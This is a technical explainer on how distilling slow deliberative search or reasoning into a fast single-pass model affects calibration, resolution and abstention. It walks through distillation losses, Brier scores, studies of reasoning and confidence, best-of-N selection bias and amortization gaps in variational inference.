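# What calibration is lost when deliberative search is distilled into a fast policy

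## What search, distillation and calibration mean

An AI system can answer a hard question slowly, by first spending computation on that question, or quickly, by answering at once from what its network learned in training. A slow system might play out lines in a game, write several solutions and compare them, or reason at length. Developers often make a quick system from a slow one by running the slow system on many questions and training a second model to produce the same outputs directly. This is usually called distillation, with the slow system as the teacher and the quick one as the student. A student can be nearly as accurate as its teacher but much worse at indicating when it is likely to be wrong.

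Suppose a system writes ten separate solutions to an arithmetic problem, and six end in 12, three in 18 and one in 20. The system answers 12 and reports 60% confidence. If its operator lets it act only above 70%, it asks a person for help instead. A developer then collects many such problems with the system's final answers and trains a student model on the pairs. When the student reads the problem, it answers 12 immediately.

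The training pair held only the problem and the number 12, so it did not record that four of the ten solutions reached other answers. If all ten had agreed, the pair would have had the same form. A single example therefore does not show how reliable its answer is, but the student may recover some of that information across many examples. If similar problems came with varied answers and the student cannot predict which one applies, it will spread its probability over several. How much it recovers depends on what the developer saved from the search and how the training used it.

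### Three forms of search

Deliberative search means using computation on a specific case before answering. Much of the literature treats it as a form of "test-time compute", which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as extra computation on a specific query after training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where that computation goes. This classification is useful here because each type of method leaves a different record of uncertainty.

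A tree search scores partial lines of play, or partial chains of reasoning, then extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Chess and Go programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero choose moves this way. The search records how many times it tried each move, and these numbers are called visit counts. If 480 of 800 trials went through one move, that move has 60% of the visits.

Repeated sampling finishes every attempt before comparing any of them. With $N$ usable answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the share of answer $a$ is

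$$\hat q(a) = \frac{\text{number of } a_i \text{ equal to } a}{N}.$$

Self-consistency chooses the most common answer among the $N$ sampled solutions, and that answer's share of the solutions can serve as a confidence estimate. The estimate is rough when $N$ is small. If 60% of all the solutions the system might write would give the answer 12, the share in a sample of ten will typically be about 15 percentage points too high or too low.

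In long reasoning, a model extends or revises a single line of thought until it stops. It has no separate attempts to compare, so it can recover from an early mistake only by correcting it later in the same line of thought. Any signs of uncertainty it leaves are in the text, for example a second attempt at a step, a remark that something looks off, or a confidence stated at the end.

Many systems combine the three. None of their records is automatically the probability that an answer is right, since a model can write the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

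A fast policy answers in one pass, or with far less computation than its teacher. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means any rule that turns a situation into an action. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes search as optimization for a specific instance. A fast policy instead applies one learned function to every case, and the extra error this causes is called the amortization gap.

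Developers accept that error because search is slow and takes a lot of computation. Generating ten solutions takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Written reasoning keeps the user waiting, since a language model needs another pass through its network for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. A popular model also answers an enormous number of queries; Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, speaks of billions over a model's lifetime. Distillation moves the extra computation into training, where it is done once. For example, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, built a family of models that choose from a list of options, such as whether a service agent should refund, replace or escalate a damaged parcel. One of the teachers reasons in writing and then gives each option a probability. The student learns to produce those probabilities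 directly, without seeing the reasoning. The 27-billion-parameter version answers in a median of 93 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, fast enough for services that could not wait for written reasoning on each request.

### The distillation loss

Let $q(a)$ be the probability the teacher gives to answer $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the student's. The standard training loss is the cross-entropy between them, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split into two parts:

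$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

$H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. The student cannot change it, so training can reduce only the second part, the KL divergence. In the arithmetic example, the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that copies them exactly has a loss of 0.90 (with natural logarithms), all of it entropy. A student that gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a loss of 1.21, and the difference of 0.31 is the KL divergence. For a model that writes text, the "answers" in the sum are the possible next tokens, and the loss is an average over all positions in the text.

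Now suppose the developer kept only the final answer. Then $q$ puts 1 on 12 and 0 on everything else, so the loss for this example becomes $-\log \pi(12)$, which is lowest when the student is certain of 12. The same formula therefore trains the student toward 60% or 100% confidence in 12, depending on what the developer saved.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL, $\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$, averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to an answer the teacher considers plausible. Reverse KL, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$, averages over the student's probabilities, so it penalizes a student for favoring answers to which the teacher gives low probability, but penalizes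 it little for leaving answers out. As the student moves all its probability onto 12, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at $\log(1/0.6)$, about 0.51. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the common shorthand of calling forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

A developer of language models also has to decide whether the teacher writes the training text (off-policy distillation) or the student does (on-policy distillation). In the on-policy case, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, including after the student has made a mistake. Practitioners tend to pair on-policy text with reverse KL, but Piskorz and colleagues vary the two choices independently, which matters for any claim about which choice made a student overconfident.

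Sometimes the teacher also has privileged information, such as the correct solution, which it is given during training but the student will not have in use. The teacher's probabilities then reflect an easier task than the student's.

### Calibration and resolution

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%, 80% are right, and of those to which it assigns 30%, 30% are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so one wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated.

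The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy. A model that averages 85% confidence and gets 70% right has a gap of 15 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in it, though. Suppose a model says 90% on half its answers and gets 80% of those right, and says 60% on the other half and gets 70% right. Its gap is zero. The expected calibration error, or ECE, catches this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the distance between confidence and accuracy in each, and averaging with weights for group size:

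$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. The model just described has an ECE of 10 points.

A predictor can have a low ECE without being informative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a predictor that always outputs the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. Similarly, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be calibrated over the year, but the forecast won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

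That forecaster lacks resolution, meaning its probabilities do not separate cases with different true success rates. For example, a system that gets 95% of its easy questions right and 45% of its hard ones, with equal numbers of each, has an accuracy of 70%. Three ways of stating its confidence compare as follows.

| Way of stating confidence | Easy half (95% right) | Hard half (45% right) | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score |
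|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Separates, calibrated | 95% | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Separates, overconfident | 99% | 75% | 17 points | 17 points | 0.193 |

The last column holds the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An answer at 80% scores $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ if it is right and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it is wrong, so lower is better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into a part for calibration, a part for resolution and a part that depends only on the base rate. In the table, the overconfident system beats the base-rate one, even though its stated probabilities are off by 17 points on average, because they still carry information about the individual question.

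The overconfident system is also easier to correct than the base-rate system. Anyone with a record of its past answers can learn to adjust its 99% to 95% and its 75% to 45%. The base-rate system can't be corrected this way because it gives 70% for both kinds of question. Telling them apart requires something new, such as another look at the question or another run of the search. I would therefore consider a student that has lost resolution worse than one that is only overconfident, even when the first has the lower ECE.

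*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows on real models that calibration error can fall while predictions get worse. It examines a published method for correcting the confidence of image classifiers. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions and skips the step that makes the probabilities sum to one. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the average calibration error to less than a tenth of its former value, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

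GLiDE shows a milder form of the same tension. Its mean confidence is 82.6% against an accuracy of 81.5%, and its ECE of 2.0% is the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models on its benchmark. Yet three other models with calibration errors between 2.6% and 4.7% have better Brier scores, because they are slightly more accurate. GLiDE also has resolution, since the 56% of its answers with confidence above 0.9 are right 97.4% of the time. A fast policy can thus be well calibrated. It is harder to say how much of GLiDE's calibration comes from the reasoning teacher, because Allahyar and colleagues also trained it on the correct answers, with a weight of 30% in the loss.

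The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Suppose the true chance of being right is 60%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.33 for saying 90% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so exaggerating makes the score worse. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between probability and outcome, saying 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48 and saying 100% gives only 0.40. A model trained on this improper rule would learn to overstate its confidence. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended Murphy's split from squared error to strictly proper scores for any finite list of outcomes.

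Cross-entropy against observed outcomes is also strictly proper, but in distillation the observed outcomes are the teacher's outputs. A student trained on final answers therefore minimizes its expected loss by matching how often the teacher gives each answer. If the teacher answers 12 almost every time and 12 is right 60% of the time, the best student under this loss is almost certain of 12, and so badly overconfident about the arithmetic.

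### What a student can lose

"Losing calibration" can refer to four different things, and a student may keep some of them while losing others.

One is the set of probabilities over answers, which in the example are 60, 30 and 10%. They show how uncertain the answer 12 is and that 18 was the serious alternative. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. If an operator knows that a refund is only somewhat more likely to be right than a replacement, they can choose whichever would do less harm if it were wrong. They can't make that comparison if all they have is a recommendation to refund.

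Stated confidence is the figure or phrase a model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 90% sure". A language model generates it as text, so it need not match the probabilities inside the network or the spread of repeated answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student's stated confidence depended on the labels used to train it. In the lowest tenth of cases, the original model stated 67.5% confidence and was right 14.1% of the time. A student trained on those statements stated 75.6%. Another student, trained on the output of a probe that estimates the chance of success from the network's internal activity, stated 29.5%, which is much closer to the actual rate but still about twice as high.

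For a user, resolution is how well a model's confidence ranks easy cases above hard ones. A student may be overconfident on every problem and still give lower confidence to the ones it tends to get wrong. An operator can then raise the threshold for acting and send the least confident fifth of answers to a person. If the ranking is lost, moving the threshold still changes how many answers are reviewed, but those answers are no more likely to be wrong than ones picked at random.

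Some behavior also depends on uncertainty, such as checking a result, asking a question, looking something up or declining to answer. Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for clarification, whereas missing knowledge calls for retrieval or for handing the case over, and a system cannot tell from a single confidence number which of the two it faces. This behavior can be lost even when the probabilities are preserved. In the opening example, the developer who collects final answers has none for problems on which the system asked for help. If those problems are dropped from the training set, the student never sees an example of asking.

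An operator can restore part of this behavior from outside the model. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish deferral, where the surrounding application rejects any answer below a chosen confidence, from abstention, where the model itself picks "I don't know" from the list of options. Deferral needs no retraining, but it relies on the model's confidence being generally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Abstention has to be trained. For knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues base the training targets on the student's own confidence rather than the teacher's, so that the student declines when it doesn't know the answer itself.

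Hedging in words is a poor substitute for either, because its frequency can depend on incidental features of the training text. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares two students that learned from a teacher's written diagnoses. Some of these texts disputed a correct answer the teacher had already seen. The student trained after such texts were filtered out expressed uncertainty less than half as often as the one trained on everything. Both students second-guessed themselves more when they were wrong, but for the filtered student the difference could have been due to chance.

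## Whether deliberation is calibrated in the first place

Distillation can lose calibration only if the deliberative search was calibrated to begin with. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether deliberation gives calibrated probabilities, partly because they measure confidence differently. Some use the confidence a model states, and others use the probability its network assigns to the answer just before writing it.

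### Confidence stated after reasoning

The best evidence in favor of deliberation comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models that reason at length with ordinary models built on the same four base networks, all of about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual questions and four of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and picked one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

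In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. The measures included the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence ranks answers no better than chance. Because the AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked, it measures resolution and is unaffected if the stated confidences are all too high.

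Factual questions give the clearest evidence, because reasoning hardly changes how many of them a model gets right. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 71.8% and an ECE of 12.9 points, and it chose one of the top two confidence ranges for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same base, had almost the same accuracy (72.7%) but an ECE of only 4.2 points. Its AUROC was barely higher (0.782 against 0.769), so in this pair reasoning mostly corrected the general level of confidence. In a pair of GLM models, the AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777, a real gain in resolution. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model, so distillation that keeps the reasoning can evidently leave a model better calibrated than an ordinary one.

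The six reasoning models were still poorly calibrated on NonambigQA, the harder factual set, with ECEs between 19.5 and 28.8 points. A student that copied any of them perfectly would also be badly overconfident on such questions.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the text went on, while the ordinary models showed no such trend and sometimes got worse. Calibration dropped when the team removed passages in which a model tried alternatives or backtracked. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also improved when shown examples of exploratory reasoning.

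Qwen3 should give the cleanest comparison because the same network can run with reasoning on or off. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 20.7 to 6.3 points with reasoning on. However, the published figures for Qwen3 with reasoning match those of QwQ, a different model, in every column, which looks like a copying error. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the other pairs also support the conclusion that reasoning improves calibration. If a model becomes better calibrated as it writes, a student that skips the writing has to get the same information from its weights.

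### Reasoning that raises confidence faster than accuracy

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 300 sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists rate their confidence in findings as low, medium, high or very high. They hid the ratings and asked models to guess them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they varied the limit on reasoning from zero to 24,576 tokens.

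The share of correct guesses rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 35.7% at 768 and climbed back to 41.7% at the maximum. The team's measure of overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second set, of substances that an international agency had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

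"Overconfidence" here means guessing a higher mark than the scientists chose. A model could guess "high", consider that guess 45% likely to be right, and still be perfectly calibrated about its own answers. Lacombe and colleagues never asked models how likely their guesses were to be right, so their result doesn't contradict the finding on stated confidence. It shows that one model overrated the scientific evidence more when it reasoned longer. Web search helped far more than reasoning, raising the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3% correct. Some of that gain may be spurious, since the reports are public and a search could find the sentence with its mark attached.

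The benchmark *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' own answers when they choose from fixed options, such as whether a message is phishing. Four open models were allowed to reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. With that limit, the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its mean confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so its overconfidence gap roughly doubled, from 11 to 22 points. Its Brier score, which here sums squared errors over all options and runs from 0 to 2, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 despite the higher accuracy.

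The way the team measured confidence may explain much of this. For open models, they read the probability of each option's label at the point where the answer begins. By then the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, and the model only has to copy it out. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the model's overall probability for the answer is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

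Suppose a model's reasoning on a question ends in answer B in 70% of runs and answer A in 30%, and that the model then gives 99% probability to whichever answer it reached. Averaged over many runs, the probability of B is about 70%. A single run doesn't show this uncertainty because it follows only one line of reasoning, so a developer who trains a student on the label probabilities from one run trains it to give 99% to the answer that run reached.

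Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their other results fit it. Closed models had to write out a probability for every option, and the three that reasoned first (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7) had the best Brier scores, from 0.232 to 0.306. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also reasoned, but the team used its label probabilities instead, and its Brier score was 0.534. Part of the difference is due to the closed models' higher accuracy. Label probabilities can also be far too high without any reasoning. Gemma-4-31B, answering directly, gave at least 99.9% to its choice on 87% of the questions.

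*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a different mechanism, called hypothesis lock-in. The first few words of the reasoning commit the model to a tentative answer. Each later word depends on the words before it, so it is more likely to support that answer than to overturn it. As the text becomes longer and more consistent, the model's confidence grows, but its chance of being right doesn't change after the first guess. Under this account, reasoning can only add overconfidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes change their answers partway through.

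Their experiment gives little support for lock-in. It used 47 trick questions, and only 574 of 1,368 calls produced a usable response. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they report that ECE fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect from lock-in. They also report an overconfidence gap above 25 points at every reasoning length. These results cannot both be true, because ECE cannot be smaller than the overconfidence gap.

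### One system with and without reasoning

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, October 2026) examines how reasoning affects a system's probabilities, using the developers' own figures. It describes a family of models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The Instant models answer in one pass. The AutoThink models, which have 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, also start with one pass and return the leading option if its probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise, the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, produces a second set of probabilities, and averages the two sets, giving the second a weight of 75%.

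In one example, a 27B model had to decide whether a company policy meant approving, denying or escalating a request to export data. In one pass, it gave 56.7% to escalating and 40.8% to approving. Its confidence was below the threshold, so it reasoned for 159 tokens, found an exception in the policy and gave 99.5% to approving, which was correct. The weighted average of the two probabilities for approving was 84.8%, so including the first pass reduced the confidence that reasoning had produced.

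The example comes from DecisionPivot, a benchmark that the same developers generated with a program so that every answer can be checked. Most of its 7,800 main questions come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer. The 27B AutoThink model answered 39% of the main questions directly and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning and averaging raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%. They corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94, so low confidence on the first pass was a good signal of where more computation would help.

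The calibration errors below, in percentage points, include a second test on 2,986 held-out questions of the kind the models had trained on.

| Model size | DecisionPivot: Instant | DecisionPivot: AutoThink | Held-out: after reasoning | Held-out: AutoThink's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| 9B | 6.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 27B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

On DecisionPivot, the two smaller AutoThink models are much better calibrated than their Instant counterparts, but the largest is no better than its counterpart. The largest is also underconfident on average, which is unusual. Averaging the first reading into the final confidence could be responsible. If a model is right 93% of the time after reasoning but the first reading keeps its final confidence near 85%, it will understate its chances of being right.

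This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Instant models process the prompt differently, letting earlier words draw on later ones, and AutoThink models had further training in how to reason. The developers also wrote the benchmark, although they report that they didn't use it to make any design choices.

On the held-out questions, the 4B AutoThink model was well calibrated when it answered directly but overconfident by 4.0 points when it reasoned. At 9B and 27B, both kinds of answer were within 1.5 points of perfect calibration. So reasoning can make a small model overconfident even when its direct answers are well calibrated, but a larger model's probabilities can stay close to calibrated after a single reasoning run. Overconfidence after one run is common, and training can evidently prevent much of it.

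In training runs by Zhuang and colleagues, longer reasoning went with worse calibration but better answers. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the 4B model for improving its probabilities and penalized it for exceeding a token budget. With a budget of 512 tokens, the model's reasoning averaged 511 tokens and its calibration error after training was 6.3 points. With a budget of 3,072, the average was 722 tokens and the error 8.1 points. With no penalty, the average was 1,186 tokens and the error 9.4 points. Across the three runs, the share of DecisionPivot pairs with both answers right rose from 52.9% to 59.9% and then 61.7%.

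Most of this damage is easy to repair with temperature scaling, the standard method, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on past answers. This spreads out or sharpens the probabilities without changing which option leads. After scaling, all three versions had calibration errors between 2.4 and 3.2 points. Reasoning had mostly made the 4B model overconfident in a consistent way.

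The developers also tested resolution by measuring what share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate among them below 5%. The share was about half for the 9B and 27B models but only 2% for the 4B model, because some of its most confident direct answers were wrong. It rose to 23% when they accepted only answers that had gone through reasoning. The 4B model's reasoned answers were therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust, even though its direct answers were better calibrated on average.

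### Choosing the best of many answers

Many slow systems end with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes several solutions, a second model called a verifier estimates how likely each is to be right, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with their 9B model as the verifier. Of the single answers it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were right, so it was slightly too cautious. When it chose the best of 32 candidates, only 78% of the winners in the same score range were right.

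Suppose each of 32 solutions to a problem has a 60% chance of being right, and the verifier's scores scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will typically be about 80%, but the solution that received it is still right only 60% of the time, because choosing the highest score selects the largest overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

A verifier calibrated on single answers can still be overconfident about the best of 32 candidates. A score of 85% can come from an easy problem, or from a hard one where the verifier happened to score the answer too high. Calibration only guarantees that the mixture of the two is right 85% of the time, and selection changes the mixture. On an easy problem, at least one of the 32 candidates will probably score above 85%, so if the best score is only 85%, the problem is probably hard.

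Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\theta$ be how easy a problem is, $h(\theta)$ how common such problems are, $f(s \mid \theta)$ how often a candidate scores $s$ on them, and $F(s \mid \theta)$ the chance that a candidate scores at most $s$. If the winner of $N$ candidates has score $s$, the probability that the problem has easiness $\theta$ is proportional to

$$h(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)\, F(s \mid \theta)^{N-1}.$$

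The last factor is the chance that none of the $N-1$ rivals scored higher. Each extra candidate reduces it by a larger proportion for easy problems than for hard ones, so the weight shifts toward hard problems as $N$ grows. The proof assumes that candidates on easier problems tend to score higher, and that a candidate with a given score is at least as likely to be right on an easier problem. Under these assumptions, accuracy at a given winning score can't rise as $N$ grows. If all problems were equally easy, the factor would make no difference and a calibrated verifier would stay calibrated.

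Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On both kinds, a fifth of candidates score between 80% and 90%, and these are right 98% of the time on easy problems and 76% on hard ones. Half of candidates score above 90% on easy problems, but only 5% do on hard ones. A single answer in the 80–90% range is then right 87% of the time. If the highest-scoring of several candidates is chosen instead, an answer in that range is right 83% of the time with two candidates, 78% with four, and 76% with 32, when almost all the chosen answers in that range come from hard problems. The assumed accuracies are close to real ones. When the developers sorted problems by the average score of the rival candidates, answers that their verifier scored at 80–90% were right 98.3% of the time in the easiest group and 75.6% in the hardest.

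With 16 candidates, selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 tested combinations of a model that writes solutions and a verifier, even after calibration on single answers. This overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. In 44 of 67 combinations, a confidence threshold that should have kept errors below 5% failed to do so once the system chose among 16 candidates.

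A developer can correct for selection by calibrating on the answers the system returns, using the winner's score, the candidates' average score, and the number of candidates. With this method, and a similar one for systems that decide when to reason, calibration gaps shrank to at most 2.7 points across 184 settings, though they reached 6.1 points on unfamiliar datasets. The correction depends on the losing candidates' scores, which a distilled student doesn't receive, so a developer training a student on winning answers and their scores has to correct the scores first. Otherwise the student will learn to assign 85% confidence to answers that are correct 78% of the time.

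### Whether speed itself costs calibration

Some fast models are built to give good probabilities from the start and need not be copies of a slower system, so they show what a single pass can do. The best known is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. It writes no text and returns a probability for each option in about a third of a second. TypeSafe AI calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether a reasoning model supplied any of the training targets.

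*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, September 2026) tested Jev on 37 public datasets. Over the 279,925 answers in which Jev chose from a list, its ECE was 2.8 points. Its confidence also had resolution. On Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall and 96.3% of the time on the half it was most confident about. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which is also independent of the company, Jev had a Brier score of 0.349 (lower is better), compared with 0.430 for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning and 0.461 for GPT-6 Luna, a small general model that wrote out its probabilities and was slightly less accurate than Jev.

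A single pass can therefore be well calibrated on average, but Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets where it chose from a list. Its calibration was worst where its accuracy was lowest. On Emotion, a set of short texts with noisy labels, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 27.9 points. On logical inference in African languages and a few others, it was right 64.0% of the time and had an ECE of 16.5 points.

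Calibration also depended on the form of the question. For single yes/no questions, Jev's probability of "yes" averaged 46.5%, against a true rate of 51.8%. When Jev judged each possible label for a text separately, its probability of "yes" averaged 20.9%, against a true rate of 4.1%. Separate judgments could not take into account that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply.

Jev's calibration error was 2.8 points on public datasets, but Zhuang and colleagues measured an error of 13.8 points on DecisionPivot, with systematic overconfidence. Jev got both questions right in only 31.0% of DecisionPivot's pairs. The tasks require sums, schedule checks and careful application of rules, which a single pass handles badly. The questions are also newly generated, so Jev can't benefit from earlier exposure to them.

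Jev may have seen some of the public datasets in training. On MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, it answered the calculation-heavy questions more accurately than the rest (94.3% against 91.3%). This is odd for a model that does no working, and the two open models in the comparison were less accurate on the calculation-heavy questions. Deußer and colleagues checked whether Jev had memorized which letter was correct. Moving the options to different letters left its accuracy unchanged, and hiding the question cut it to 31.5%, close to chance. These checks rule out the crudest kinds of memorization, but Deußer and colleagues still consider it most plausible that Jev saw the questions with their answers in training. If so, its high confidence on those questions was justified by memory and is little evidence of how it would judge a new problem.

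The poor calibration on DecisionPivot still isn't a general result of answering quickly. StartLux's 27B Instant model also answers in one pass, and its calibration error there was 5.1 points. Even the 4B version, which got far fewer pairs right, had an error of 7.3. Both models had trained on other computer-generated procedural questions, which may have matched their confidence to how often quick answers to such questions fail. Calibration suffers when the cases a model meets differ from those on which it learned its confidence, and a model that can't work through an unfamiliar problem is less likely to detect the difference.

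Ordinary language models can roughly match Jev without special training. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) gave open models lettered options, read the probabilities of the letters in one pass, and applied temperature scaling. On a score that weights accuracy and calibration equally, Gemma 4 31B reached 79.6 and Jev 80.1. Fine-tuning Gemma on 261,561 questions raised its score to 89.0. Most of the training targets were based at least partly on the average of two answers from a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B. Two answers give only a rough estimate of that model's uncertainty.

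Here the student was distilled from a deliberating teacher and ended up better than it started. It is unclear how much the teacher's uncertainty contributed, because the team mixed the teacher's answers with human labels and answers computed by program. The software that serves the finished model then moves any yes/no probability between 20% and 80% to the nearer end of that range. This discards part of what the model learned, and users never see an answer near 50%.

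## The amortization gap between solving each case and answering at once

A perfectly calibrated teacher can still produce a badly calibrated student, because the student must handle every case with one learned function. Statisticians face a simpler version of this problem, in which they can measure how much accuracy they lose by using the faster method. The slow method searches for the best description of what a given set of data implies, while the fast one trains a network to produce such a description in one pass.

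Suppose a model generates each image $x$ of a handwritten digit from hidden features $z$, such as the digit's shape and slant. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each combination of features given the image. It is usually impossible to compute exactly. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the member closest to the posterior, repeating the search for every image. Amortized inference trains one network, the encoder, to output a member of the family immediately for any image.

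An encoder usually trains on the same objective that the search optimizes, not on the search's results, so this isn't strictly distillation. But the encoder has the same limitation as a fast policy.

### Splitting the error in two

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the error that comes from the simple family from the error that comes from the encoder. Their derivation starts from an identity that holds for any distribution $q$ over the hidden features:

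$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L}[q] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(z \mid x)\,p(x)$ gives $\mathcal{L}[q] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is at most $\log p(x)$. For a given image and model, $\log p(x)$ is fixed, so raising $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is the same as bringing $q$ closer to the posterior.

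Let $q^*$ be the best member of the family for this image, and $\hat q$ the one the encoder outputs. Then

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[\hat q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[\hat q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap is the distance between the posterior and the nearest member of the family, so more search cannot reduce it. The amortization gap is the additional error that arises when the encoder answers at once instead of searching for the best member for each case.

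To measure the gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the small color photographs in CIFAR-10. They found $q^*$ by optimizing separately for each of 1,000 images, or 100 for CIFAR, and estimated $\log p(x)$ by drawing many samples. The simple family treats the hidden features as independent bell curves, and the flexible one can take more complicated shapes. The gaps are in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, in probability.

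| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simple | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simple | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR | Simple | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |
| CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | not tested |

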